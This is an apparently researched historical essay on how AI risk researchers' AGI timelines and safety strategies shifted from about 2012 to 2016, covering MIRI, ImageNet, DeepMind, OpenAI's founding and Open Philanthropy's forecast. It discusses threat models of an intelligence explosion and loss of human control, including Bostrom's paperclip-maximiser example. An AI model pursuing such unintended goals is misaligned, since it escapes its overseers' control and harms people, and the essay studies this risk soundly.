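# How the deep learning surge after 2012 shortened AI risk timelines and reshaped safety research

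## What AI risk researchers expected and planned in the early 2010s

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a global catastrophe, including human extinction. In the early 2010s, a loose network of researchers, funders and forum writers, the AI risk community, took that possibility seriously, and many of them expected the technology to be decades away. Deep learning trains neural networks with many layers to fit data, so that a system learns its behaviour instead of following a programmer's rules. Between 2012 and 2020, it brought rapid gains in image recognition, game playing and language modelling, and many people in the community came to expect advanced AI sooner. Early safety work was largely mathematics and philosophy about hypothetical machines, but by the end of the decade much of it consisted of experiments on learning systems like those companies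 were building.

AI risk researchers were concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do roughly any intellectual task a human can. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey they first issued in 2013, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) contrasted AGI with the "narrow" AI of the day, such as a chess program, which matches people in one domain. An AGI would match people in many domains, including ones new to it. Sotala and Yampolskiy reported that many researchers expected AGI within 20 to 100 years. A person's *timeline* is a probability distribution over possible arrival dates, but people usually give only its median, the year by which they think AGI is as likely as not to exist. Someone whose median is 2065 may still see a real chance of AGI by 2035.

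Two institutions did much of the early thinking about AI risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, it was originally called the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and aimed to build a safe self-improving AI itself. Luke Muehlhauser ran MIRI from 2011 to 2015 and in 2013 shifted its focus from outreach towards mathematical research. The Future of Humanity Institute was a research centre at the University of Oxford led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who thought it somewhat likely that machines would overtake human intelligence this century but did not argue that a breakthrough was near. The two groups published little of what they discussed. A participant in the forum discussion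 *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress* described thousands of hours of dialogue about strategy, almost none of it in print.

They feared an "intelligence explosion". Slate Star Codex's *Tumblr on MIRI* (2014), a blog post by a writer who had once done odd jobs for the institute, describes for outsiders how a few key insights could quickly yield computers so much smarter than people that the machines' decisions would settle nearly everything about the future. The wrong goals would be enough to make such a machine harmful, even without malice, and nearly right goals might not be good enough. MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013) compares the problem to dialling a phone number, where getting nine of the ten digits right does not reach someone who is 90% similar to the person you wanted.

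*Alignment* is the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. MIRI at the time spoke of "Friendly AI", meaning an AI whose goals are good for humanity and stay that way as it rewrites itself. To achieve this, MIRI wanted a *foundational theory*, a mathematical account of how an ideal reasoning agent should think, choose and keep its goals, before anyone built such an agent. MIRI later called its version agent foundations.

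### The research-first strategy

MIRI planned to solve the theory of safe AI before anyone could build AGI, without trying to halt AI development in the meantime. The plan depended on four premises: AGI was probably decades away, nobody could realistically stop it, researchers could finish the theory in time, and the theory would apply to whichever AGI design came first.

Muehlhauser argued in "The AI Problem, with Solutions," a chapter of his online book *Facing the Intelligence Explosion*, that AI is coming as long as science continues. He likened humanity to a boulder on a mountain peak, bound to roll down one side or another. He allowed that a stable worldwide totalitarianism could halt science, but thought this unlikely. MIRI also had reason to think a campaign against reckless developers would miss the main difficulty, which was that nobody, not even well-meaning developers, knew how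 to build a self-modifying AI with known and stable preferences. Sotala, who had a MIRI affiliation, and Yampolskiy were less pessimistic about policy and listed regulation among the most promising medium-term responses.

Even if nobody can stop AI, people can still influence the order in which knowledge arrives. Muehlhauser used the term *differential intellectual progress* for putting knowledge that reduces risk ahead of knowledge that increases it. *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive Sum Project* notes that he and Anna Salamon had proposed the idea for AI in a 2012 paper. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, traces an older, related term, "differential technological development", to a 2002 paper by Bostrom. It refers to the policy of holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Applied to AI, the principle means that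 safety work should outpace capability work, so that the first superhuman AI is a safe one. Muehlhauser called this a race, while admitting that the description was oversimplified, and he thought capability research was ahead and extending its lead. MIRI therefore hoped to make the theory come first, but was not forecasting that this would happen if everyone carried on as before.

In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?*, posted on LessWrong, the discussion forum he founded, Yudkowsky (2013) suggested that slower economic growth might improve the chances of developing Friendly AI (FAI) before unsafe AI. He thought safety theory was mathematical work that depended on insights, each building on the one before, so adding people would help only so much. Builders of unsafe AI could more easily work on many pieces at once, and they gained more from extra computing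 power. Faster growth would therefore favour them by supplying more people and computers, while slower growth would give safety theorists more years to work. He wrote that he would prefer a world in which the default path to unsafe AI ended in 2055 instead of 2035.

Wei Dai, a regular on the forum, illustrated a related argument with hypothetical numbers. Suppose unsafe AGI takes 1,000 units of work and safe AGI takes 2,000, and each year the world does 10 units of work on unsafe AGI and 1 on safe AGI. In a stagnant economy, unsafe AGI arrives after 100 years. If the economy and both efforts grow at 5% a year, it arrives after about 35. Either way, safety researchers will have done only 100 of their 2,000 units by then, because they work at a tenth of the builders' pace. Growth leaves about 65 fewer years for that ratio to change, and it would have to change a great deal for the safety work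 to be nearly ready in time. Yudkowsky thought it might change because the movement of people already sympathetic to the cause was growing faster than the economy.

Paul Christiano, a theoretical computer scientist who had worked on MIRI's mathematics, thought the argument about growth required too many things to be true at once, including that the future depends mainly on whether AGI is friendly, that AGI is coming quite soon, and that a theory of stable goals decides which kind arrives. He saw no justification for giving any of these better than even odds, and put the probability that all were true below 1%. Yudkowsky replied that a critic can make any event, even the moon landing, look impossible by listing steps that later prove unnecessary and leaving out other routes to the same result. This is a fair warning about method, but it does not show that the steps Christiano listed were dispensable,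 and the research-first strategy relied on several of them.

MIRI's leaders knew they could not count on their theory fitting the winning AGI design. In October 2013 Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser defended their strategy to Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and two sceptics with an interest in machine learning, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Yudkowsky says he never had much hope of making an arbitrary AGI project safe by handing it MIRI's results thirty years later. The project would have to share MIRI's level of concern and build on it from the start. Muehlhauser compared this with autopilot software, where the need for guarantees shapes the whole architecture. He also guessed that the quickest route to AGI was "some massive kluge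 of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", which is very different from what a safety-minded designer would make. The theory would therefore apply to the winning design only if its builders accepted the theory, as MIRI acknowledged when it called for a careful project with some advantage over its sloppier competitors.

Amodei asked Yudkowsky to suppose that within ten or twenty years Google built a vision system about as good as the human visual cortex. Because it would be built by statistical learning with neural networks, nobody would understand its workings in detail. Amodei asked whether a Friendly AI could include such a system. Yudkowsky was mostly comfortable with that, provided people understood the learning algorithm and the module only formed beliefs about the world. He was more worried about learning that directly shaped the system's actions, and most worried when those actions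 included changing its own code. He reasoned that a system can correct false beliefs when its predictions fail, but it gets no such signal when its goals drift.

Steinhardt doubted that safety had to be built into a system from the start. He thought that the more technical safety work people did, the later in a system's construction they could add it. He also wanted to rely less on formal proof and more on statistical evidence. Yudkowsky said he trusted statistics when the next case came from the same distribution as the last thousand, but he argued that a machine that had just become far more intelligent than its testers would not.

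### Muehlhauser's case against confident dates

The remaining premise, that AGI was probably decades off, was a forecast, and Muehlhauser reviewed the state of AI forecasting in MIRI's *When Will AI Be Created?* in May 2013. His conclusion was deliberately loose. He wrote that nobody should be confident, by which he meant 70% sure, that AI would come in the next 30 years (by 2043) or that it would take more than 100 (after 2113). These limits exclude very little, since they allow either a 65% chance of AI within three decades or a 65% chance that it would take more than a century.

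The estimate was this loose partly because Muehlhauser did not think expert opinion could tighten it. Most surveys had over-sampled enthusiasts. He also took a more general reason for doubt from an earlier study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala. Research on expertise finds that people develop sound judgement where they get regular feedback on a stable kind of problem. Astronomers predicting eclipses get that feedback, but a computer scientist predicting the first AGI has no earlier cases to learn from. Muehlhauser granted that a 1973 survey had held up well, since its most common answer was "more than 50 years", but that answer could mean several decades or several millennia.

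Hardware trends were an unreliable basis for forecasts for a different reason. Computing power per dollar had risen steadily for decades, and the writer Vernor Vinge had based a well-known 1993 forecast on that rise. But a machine fast enough to run an AGI is no use without the program, as Vinge later acknowledged, and software progressed unevenly. Muehlhauser illustrated this with a remark the mathematician David Hilbert made in the 1920s. Hilbert expected the Riemann hypothesis to be proved first and Fermat's last theorem second, and he expected no proof of a certain result about the square root of two within his listeners' lifetimes. The result about the square root of two was proved within a few years, Fermat's last theorem was proved in 1994, and the Riemann hypothesis was still open when Muehlhauser wrote.

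Muehlhauser accepted that extrapolation sometimes works, and gave chess as an example. In 1989 the computer scientist David Levy asked participants at the computer chess world championship when a program would beat the human champion. One named the right year, 1997, while thirteen guessed too early, twenty-eight guessed too late, and one said never. Forecasters who extended the trend in playing strength were almost exactly right. But chess also showed the limits of the method. In 1976 the statistician I. J. Good had supposed that a grandmaster-level program would bring machines close to superhuman intelligence, but chess programs reached that level without doing so. To predict general AI by extrapolation, forecasters would need a measure on which progress is regular enough to extend and a high score reliably means that general AI has arrived. Muehlhauser knew of no measure that met both conditions.

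MIRI's essay also lists events that might speed up or slow down AI development. Those that might speed it up include a breakthrough in neuroscience, drugs or genetic selection to make scientists more capable, quantum computing, and a "Sputnik moment" that sets off a race between nations. Advances in machine learning are not among them. The essay cites natural language processing as an example of a field where the easy discoveries had already been made and each new gain took more effort.

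### 2065, 2035 and 2025

That summer, in a LessWrong thread about one of MIRI's research workshops, Muehlhauser put his own median estimate for AGI at about 2065, provided science did not come to a general halt. He said no published progress in AI had changed this estimate, because the field was advancing about as he expected. He had moved it slightly later only after learning how badly governments and other elites had handled the causes of the 2008 financial crisis, which led him to expect less economic growth.

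A commenter who worked as a systems engineer found 2065 startling and gave 2025 as his own answer. Muehlhauser replied that Yudkowsky's timeline was also shorter than his own, with a median of around 2035, if he remembered correctly. This second-hand figure deserves some caution, although Yudkowsky's post on economic growth also uses 2035 as its example of a default date. In a comment at Econlib (2016), an economics website, Yudkowsky declined to name any year and added that nobody else had good knowledge of the matter either. If Muehlhauser's recollection was right, the medians of the two men at the head of the same institute differed by thirty years, and both were well inside the limits of the May essay.

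The commenter arrived at the date through something like project planning. OpenCog, an open-source AGI project led by the researcher Ben Goertzel, had design documents for a complete architecture. The commenter estimated that building it would take about ten years with existing resources, added 50% for the usual software delays, then removed the extra time on the grounds that more money would speed up the work. Muehlhauser thought OpenCog looked unpromising and said he wished there were a practical way to bet on the apocalypse.

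The commenter then asked what MIRI would do differently if it expected AGI in about 2025. Muehlhauser answered that if MIRI had believed this a year and a half earlier, it would have dropped its longer-term investments, including its research on strategy and forecasting and the Center for Applied Rationality, a sister organisation that taught reasoning skills. It would have built the most persuasive case it could that AI was near and presented it to every wealthy person it knew. It would have used the money it raised to hire the best mathematicians willing to do the work, and then done almost nothing except Friendly AI theory in-house. He added that Yudkowsky and others might have chosen differently.

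No part of this emergency plan involves training a learning system or running an experiment on one. If Muehlhauser had expected AI forty years sooner, he would have changed the budget and the pace but still spent the money on mathematics, because he believed that a safe AI needed a theoretical foundation whenever it came. MIRI's turn to technical work in 2013 also had little to do with timelines. In the Open Philanthropy conversation he said, among other reasons, that nobody else would do the work, that technical problems attracted stronger thinkers than strategy did, and that universities took them more seriously. According to MIRI's *2013 in Review*, the workshops that followed served to find researchers worth hiring, spread the agenda and make progress on open problems in the theory. A shorter timeline could lead someone to machine-learning-based safety research, which studies or trains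 learning systems and tests ideas by experiment, only if they also believed that the theory would not be finished in time or would not fit the systems people were going to build.

The commenter thought that a complete and proven design for a Friendly AI, before anyone wrote self-modifying code, would be welcome but was unrealistic, and that slowing the field down was hopeless because the components of AGI were too profitable. Abstract work on a provably safe design, the commenter argued, was worth nothing until it was complete, whereas a precaution suited to a real project might reduce the danger somewhat even if it guaranteed nothing. The commenter therefore wanted MIRI to assess each active AGI project, judge whether and how soon it could lead to a sudden takeoff, and publish its particular risks with possible remedies. Theoretical work could continue alongside in case it paid off. The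 commenter had confidence in OpenCog's design, in which engineers planned separate mechanisms for different kinds of memory and connected them through a common format for representing knowledge.

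## From ImageNet to the founding of OpenAI, 2012 to 2015

OpenCog's engineers meant to design each mechanism of an artificial mind by hand, and until 2012 most computer vision researchers took a similar approach in their own field. They wrote programs to measure features they had chosen, such as the direction of edges in a photograph, and used a fairly simple learning algorithm only to sort those measurements into categories. In the 2012 ImageNet contest, a neural network that learned its own features beat these programs by a wide margin. Within two years, almost every team in the contest was using the same kind of network.

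### The 2012 result

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million labelled photographs. From 2010 its creators ran an annual contest on part of it, in which programs trained on about 1.2 million photographs and then sorted new ones into 1,000 categories. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, the organisers' report on the first five years, explain that each photograph carried only one label, even if it showed several things. A picture labelled "strawberry" might also contain an apple, so the organisers let a program make five guesses for each photograph to avoid penalising a reasonable answer. The *top-5 error* is the share of test photographs for which none of the five guesses matches the label.

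Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a convolutional neural network in the 2012 ImageNet competition and described it in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012). A convolutional network slides small filters across an image and records where each one matches. The first layer of the Toronto network had 96 filters, each 11 pixels square, and after training many of them responded to edges at particular angles or to blobs of colour. Four more convolutional layers combined these matches into larger patterns, and three final layers turned the patterns into a probability for each of the 1,000 categories. The network learned its filters through training rather than having them designed by hand. Its 60 million parameters, or adjustable numbers, started almost entirely at random, and after every 128 photographs the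 training procedure changed them slightly to make the correct labels more probable.

Researchers had studied networks of this type since the 1980s but had struggled to train ones with many layers. When their paper was reprinted, the Toronto group blamed this on a shortage of labelled data and computing power. ImageNet supplied the data, and graphics processors, chips developed for video games, supplied the computing power. The group trained the network on two of these chips for five to six days, going through the 1.2 million photographs about 90 times. They split the network between the chips because it was too large for the memory of one. To stop it from memorising the training photographs, they showed it shifted and mirrored copies and switched off a random half of the neurons in two of its layers at each training step.

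Averaging the predictions of five such networks gave a top-5 error of 16.4%. Adding two more that had first trained on the full ImageNet collection lowered it to 15.3%. The runner-up, a University of Tokyo team using hand-designed features, had an error of 26.2%, slightly worse than the 25.8% that won in 2011. The older approach did not improve that year, while the new one cut the error by more than a third. Comparisons between years are approximate because the organisers changed some categories, but the gap of more than ten percentage points was between two entries in the same contest.

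### Error rates up to 2015

The Toronto group wrote that all their experiments suggested they could get better results just by waiting for faster processors and bigger datasets. MIRI's forecasting essay had instead described software progress as uneven and dependent on insights that nobody could schedule. Over the next three years the error kept falling, partly because of new network designs. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced a design in which groups of layers learn a correction to their input instead of a complete replacement for it. This made it possible to train the networks that won the 2015 contest, which had up to 152 layers, compared with eight in the Toronto network.

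| Date | Team | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 contest | NEC and partners, hand-designed features | 28.2% |
| 2011 contest | Xerox, hand-designed features | 25.8% |
| 2012 contest | University of Toronto | 16.4% (15.3% with extra data) |
| 2013 contest | Clarifai | 11.7% |
| 2014 contest | Google | 6.7% |
| February 2015, outside the contest | Microsoft Research | 4.94% |
| 2015 contest | Microsoft Research | 3.57% |

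The 5.1% human error rate usually compared with these figures comes from one person, who practised on 500 photographs and then labelled 1,500 test photographs at roughly one a minute. A second annotator, who practised on only 100, had an error rate of 12.0%, often because the right category had not come to mind. Russakovsky and colleagues found that people and the 2014 winning program made different kinds of errors. More than a third of the first annotator's errors were confusions between similar kinds of animal, in a dataset with more than 120 breeds of dog. The program made few of those errors, but small or thin objects and photo filters caused it to make mistakes that the human rarely made.

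The 4.94% result, in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015), was the first published score below 5.1%. The paper warns that this does not mean machines see better than people in general. For forecasting, Muehlhauser had wanted a measure on which progress is regular and a high score reliably means that general AI has arrived. ImageNet partly met the first condition but not the second, since a program could classify nearly every photograph correctly and be unable to do anything else. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the organisers retired the classification contest in 2017, when the winning error was 2.25%.

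### DeepMind's Atari system

DeepMind, a London company founded in 2010, used the same kind of network to choose actions. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues trained it to play games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from a reward, here the change in the game score, rather than from correct answers. The reward may arrive thousands of steps after the action that earned it.

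The system starts from the pixels on the screen. It shrinks each image to a grey square of 84 by 84 pixels and stacks the latest four, since a single frame of Pong does not show which way the ball is moving. The stack goes into a convolutional network with one output for each possible joystick action (4 to 18, depending on the game). Each output is an *action value*, an estimate of the total future score if the system takes that action now and plays as well as possible afterwards. Later points count for slightly less. The system normally picks the action with the highest value but makes some random moves to explore. All its moves are random at the start of training, and the random share falls to a tenth over the first million frames.

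Nobody supplies the true action values, so the network has to learn from its own later estimates. After a move, the system works out a target for the value it should have predicted:

target = *r* + γ × (highest action value in the next situation)

Here *r* is the reward from the move, and γ, a number slightly below one, is the discount on later points. Suppose the network values a move at 8, the move scores 1 point, and the best action in the next situation has a value of 10. With a discount of 0.9, the target is 1 + 9 = 10, so training raises the estimate towards 10. Over millions of frames, these corrections also raise the estimates for the earlier moves that made scoring possible.

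Earlier researchers had found that this kind of learning could become unstable with neural networks. Successive frames are very similar, and each change to the network alters how the system plays and therefore what it sees next. To address this, DeepMind's system stored its last million moves and drew 32 at random for each update. The 2015 version also calculated its targets with an older copy of the network, refreshed only at intervals, so the targets did not shift with every update.

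The system in the 2013 paper played seven games with the same network design and training settings. It beat all earlier learning methods on six of them and an expert human player on three. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015), in *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, extended the test to 49 games and scored each on a scale where random play is 0 and a professional games tester is 100. The system scored above 75 on 29 games. In Breakout, it learned to dig a tunnel through the side of the wall and send the ball behind it, where the ball destroyed many blocks. It failed at Montezuma's Revenge, which requires long-range planning. *Learning to Play* (2026) dates success across a set of 57 Atari games to 2020.

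ImageNet was the larger shock to computer vision, but the Atari result bore more directly on AGI. The Toronto network did one task and needed more than a million human labels to learn it. DeepMind's system learned to act, guided only by a score, and the same design worked for boxing, driving and shooting games. That range mattered because an earlier, famous success in reinforcement learning had proved hard to repeat. The program TD-Gammon had reached a superhuman level at backgammon some twenty years before, but early attempts to apply its method to chess, Go and checkers did less well, and many researchers concluded that backgammon was a special case. Mnih and colleagues presented their work as a step towards a single algorithm for a wide range of tasks, which they called a central goal of general AI.

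The generality had limits. DeepMind used the same learning method for every game but trained a separate network for each, so skill at one game did not carry over to another. The system also needed frequent, unambiguous scores to do well, and few problems outside games provide them.

In the October 2013 conversation about MIRI's strategy, Yudkowsky had worried about learning that directly shapes a system's actions. DeepMind's Atari work, published two months later, was a small, harmless example. Its network estimated the value of each action directly from pixels, without building an explicit model of the game that anyone could inspect.

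### Google buys DeepMind

DeepMind's founders had wanted to build AGI from the beginning. Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* describes Demis Hassabis, the company's chief executive, nervously announcing that ambition at a San Francisco conference in August 2010. Google confirmed on 27 January 2014 that it was buying DeepMind. *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014), an AFP report, cites estimates of $400 million to $500 million, while The Spectator's *Unravelling the infinite mysteries of physics* gives $650 million and names Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg as rival bidders. The Spectator also says DeepMind had done nothing of note by then, which overlooks the Atari system it had first described in a paper the month before.

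The sale reportedly came with safety conditions. TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on The Infinity Machine* (2026), a summary of an interview with Hassabis's biographer, lists a ban on weapons applications and an independent committee to oversee any use of AGI. It also reports Mallaby's view that Hassabis has since not fully kept the military commitment. The technology site 9to5Google, relaying Hodson's article, describes a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which gave an ethics board control of any AGI that DeepMind built, "whenever it may be created", and barred Google from taking over DeepMind's intellectual property on its own authority. This account comes from a person familiar with the deal, not from a published contract.

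If the reports are right, people selling a company for hundreds of millions of dollars took the possibility of AGI seriously enough to bargain over who would control it. This is weak evidence about when they expected AGI, because a clause that applies whenever AGI arrives is equally useful whether they expected it in ten years or sixty.

### *Superintelligence* and the dates people gave

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, published later in 2014, gave the risk argument its most detailed form. Bostrom's central case was an intelligence explosion that produces a very powerful agent with the wrong objectives. In one of his simplified examples, a factory AI told to maximise paperclip production does exactly that, converting first the Earth and then much of the universe into paperclips.

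The book did not base this argument on recent progress or predict that AGI was close. It guessed that programs would need about another decade to beat the best human players at the board game Go. For dates, Bostrom relied on surveys he had run with the philosopher Vincent Müller about high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. *Superintelligence Reading Group 2* (2014), a set of discussion notes on LessWrong, gives the combined median estimates as a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075.

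Surveys from these years and earlier show no general move towards earlier dates for human-level AI after ImageNet, though the samples were small and the questions differed, so a modest shift could have gone undetected. People at a 2009 conference on AGI gave a median of 2040, as did the AGI researchers in Bostrom and Müller's later survey. Participants in a 2011 survey by the Future of Humanity Institute gave a median of 2050, and the medians of the groups in Bostrom and Müller's survey lay between 2040 and 2050. LessWrong readers' median date did not move in these years either. Muehlhauser said in the summer of 2013, when the ImageNet result was already well known, that no published progress had changed his estimate.

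It is unclear how much weight such dates deserve, because researchers' answers evidently depended a good deal on the question. The economist Robin Hanson had asked researchers how far their own branch of AI had come in the past 20 years, as a share of the distance to human-level ability. Most answered 10% or less, and few saw the pace increasing. At that rate, reaching human level would take about 200 years, several times longer than researchers said when asked directly for a date.

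Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, suspected that surveyed researchers were giving off-the-cuff answers. He saw reasons why their dates might be too early, such as enthusiasts being more likely to answer. He also saw one important reason why they might be too late, which was that people who extrapolate from the past pace of research may overlook how fast the field is growing. Google, Facebook and Baidu had all opened large AI laboratories since 2010, and one prominent researcher thought that industry had probably invested more in the previous five years than governments had since the 1950s. Karnofsky's organisation, Open Philanthropy, took the recent progress into account in its own forecast.

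Concern for their reputations could also distort the dates researchers gave for AGI. The reading group notes cite a remark by the AI researcher Nils Nilsson that his colleagues, wary after earlier failed predictions, tried to protect their reputations by concentrating on modest goals. If talking about AGI could damage a career, some researchers would have given later dates than they believed, or kept quiet. Once the subject became acceptable, the dates they gave in public could become earlier even if their beliefs hadn't changed.

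### The Puerto Rico conference

AI risk became a much more acceptable subject in January 2015. The Future of Life Institute, a new nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, brought AI researchers and people from the risk community together at a conference in Puerto Rico. An open letter followed, calling for more research to make increasingly capable AI systems "robust and beneficial", and a longer document attached to it listed research priorities. Prominent machine learning researchers signed the letter, along with other scientists and technology entrepreneurs.

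GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) shows what this changed for one potential funder. GiveWell already knew the arguments about AI risk but was puzzled that mainstream computer scientists had paid them so little attention. It had begun to investigate why when it heard about the conference, and it paused the investigation to attend. The conference helped clarify whether experts took the arguments seriously. In August 2015, GiveWell thought that machines might outperform people in nearly all intellectual fields within decades, and that confident forecasts were difficult or impossible. That estimate is hardly narrower than Muehlhauser's 2013 conclusion.

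It was less clear what the signatories had agreed to. Loss of control over advanced AI was one of many concerns in the priorities document, so a researcher could support the document because of an interest in self-driving cars or software security. GiveWell admitted that it did not know how many signatories thought loss of control was worth studying. It argued that there was reason for concern either way, because either experts shared the worry or the people best placed to examine the risk had signed without examining it. The second possibility is a weaker reason for concern, since careless signatures would show that experts had neglected the question, but not that the danger was real or how soon it might arrive.

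Money followed quickly. Musk gave the institute $10 million to pass on to researchers. MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute each had a budget of about $1 million a year, so the gift equalled roughly five years of their combined spending. The institute's call for proposals divided the technical work into four areas:

- verification, or proving that a system has the properties its designers specified
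- validity, or making sure that a system which meets its specification does not have unwanted effects
- security against deliberate manipulation
- control, or keeping meaningful human authority over a system once it is running

MIRI's concerns fitted under several of these headings, but so did ordinary questions about software, and the programme also invited work on law, economics and policy. Applicants did not need to believe in an intelligence explosion or have a view on when AGI would arrive. GiveWell's scientific advisers, Amodei and Steinhardt, recommended work on existing learning methods. They wanted algorithms that could learn values and goals without a programmer having to write them down, and systems that could better estimate how reliable their own predictions were. GiveWell had the impression that machine learning had advanced much further in acquiring knowledge than in acquiring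 suitable goals.

### Musk, Altman and the founding of OpenAI

Musk is the clearest case from these years of a prominent person naming an early date. In a 2014 comment on the website Edge, preserved in Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of DeepMind*, he wrote that people without direct exposure to groups like DeepMind had no idea how fast AI was advancing. He put the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" within five years, or "10 years at most". This was a far shorter horizon than the surveys gave, though something seriously dangerous could fall well short of AGI. Musk also attributed his alarm to what he had seen of current research, a link that is missing from most of the other evidence from this period. But without an earlier estimate from him, the comment doesn't show that his timeline had shortened.

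Elon Musk had already tried to buy DeepMind in early 2014, allegedly to safeguard the company for humanity, and was still bitter about losing a year later, according to Mallaby's biography of Hassabis as quoted in the LessWrong post *Book review*. Hassabis hoped to limit the risk from AI by gathering the best developers in a single team, with a clear enough lead that it would not have to cut corners to stay ahead. People sometimes likened this idea to the Manhattan Project.

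On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, then president of the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. In June he proposed that its mission should be to create the first general AI, with safety as a basic requirement. The emails became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI.

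Altman shared MIRI's premise that nobody could realistically prevent AI, but he wanted to start a careful project at once rather than wait for a theory. Neither of these two emails gives a year for AGI. They are urgent because Google was ahead, and a person could feel that urgency whether they expected AGI in 2025 or in 2050.

Musk and Altman announced OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit, with themselves as co-chairs. Karnofsky notes that its funders had committed $1 billion. Mallaby writes that Hassabis was furious. Musk and another OpenAI backer, the investor Reid Hoffman, had heard DeepMind's plans at a meeting of its safety board at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, and Hassabis believed they had used what they learned against him. DeepMind now had a well-funded competitor that was founded partly in the name of safety.

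In its public announcement, OpenAI was more cautious about timing than Musk had been. It described current systems as impressive but narrow and said that AI's surprising history made it hard to predict when human-level AI might come within reach. Its research director, Ilya Sutskever, had helped build the network that won the ImageNet contest three years earlier.

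## Open Philanthropy's 2016 forecast

In May 2016, five months after OpenAI's launch, Holden Karnofsky estimated at least a 10% chance that AI would transform the world within 20 years. He ran Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that had grown out of GiveWell and is now called Coefficient Giving. He gave the estimate while explaining why the organisation would make AI risk a major priority that year. In 2012, he had told donors that withholding money from MIRI would probably help its cause more than donating.

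### Karnofsky's change of mind

Karnofsky first heard MIRI's arguments in 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell. In a June 2010 GiveWell blog post, he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and deserved serious discussion, but that MIRI was not a strong opportunity for donors (GiveWell, 2010).

In May 2012 Karnofsky set out his objections on LessWrong. He asked readers to imagine that MIRI had built a superintelligent machine, and that 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people had checked the argument that its goals were friendly. He still put the chance of disaster above 90%, because nobody would have tested the theory by experiment. He also thought developers could avoid much of the danger by building a "tool" instead of an "agent". A tool such as Google Maps scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it.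 An agent would work out the best action and carry it out. Nearly all existing software could run as a tool, so he expected the same of AGI and thought MIRI's theory would most likely be irrelevant.

Timing was a minor point in this critique, so a shorter timeline alone would not have won Karnofsky over. He said it was unclear whether AGI would come soon enough to matter, but added that he would have found MIRI's case strong if his only doubts had been of that sort.

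Holden Karnofsky described what changed his mind in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, a long personal account that Open Philanthropy published in September 2016. The most important change was in his view of experts. He had assumed that every important subject has them, and that if computer scientists ignored MIRI's arguments, they probably had good answers. In 2013 he moved to San Francisco and met more people who worked on AI. He gathered that their colleagues mostly had no particular answers and were either uninterested or afraid of appearing unserious. He expected AI researchers to ignore or pan *Superintelligence* and was surprised by its reception. By early 2015, after the Puerto Rico conference, he had concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise and that the experts who had stayed silent did not have an unstated rebuttal.

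Deep learning mattered too, at first because it weakened his argument about tools. Reinforcement learning, the method behind DeepMind's Atari system, trains a program to act, so an agent might be easier and faster to build than a tool. Deep networks are also hard to inspect, whereas he had expected a tool to show its reasoning. Separately, he said that he had changed his mind during 2015 about how soon transformative AI might arrive. He called this change significant but gave no figure for his earlier view, so its size is unknown.

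### What he forecast

Karnofsky used the term *transformative AI* for AI that sets off a transition at least as great as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He also gave a more detailed definition, under which AI would qualify if it met any one of three conditions:

- It could do everything human scientists do in developing another technology, and that technology went on to drive such a transition.
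- It could do the work that made up most full-time jobs, or more than half of all wages, in 2016, at a cost similar to employing people.
- It was itself the main driver of such a transition, for example through surveillance or autonomous weapons.

Transformative AI is mostly a lower bar than AGI. A system that greatly accelerated science would qualify even if it lacked many ordinary human abilities, so someone could reasonably expect transformative AI before AGI.

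Karnofsky put the probability of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more. He held this view with "moderate" robustness, meaning he was fairly but not highly confident that the most thorough possible investigation would also arrive at 10% or more. He held with high robustness that the probability was at least 1%.

Both figures are minimums. Karnofsky gave no median date, and he thought it quite plausible that transformative AI was more than 100 years away. Someone who shared Muehlhauser's 2013 median of 2065 could also have accepted the 10% figure. The forecast therefore departed less from earlier opinion than it may appear, although a large funder was now prepared to act on it.

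### Surveys and hardware trends

The usual evidence already supported a figure of about 10%. Bostrom and Müller had asked the 100 most-cited living AI scientists when high-level machine intelligence would have a 10% chance of existing. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034, both within Karnofsky's 20-year window. But he put little weight on these answers, which he suspected were off the cuff. He also thought averaging them could be misleading, because if a few approaches to AI were general enough to succeed by themselves, the average would give the people working on them no more weight than everyone else.

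Muehlhauser (2015), in *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?*, a study for Open Philanthropy, suggested another reason to doubt AI forecasts. People with no idea when a technology will arrive may say 10 to 50 years, because anything sooner seems to require a clear path and anything later sounds overconfident. Judging by eye from a chart of past predictions, he thought the median predicted date had moved about a year later with each passing year.

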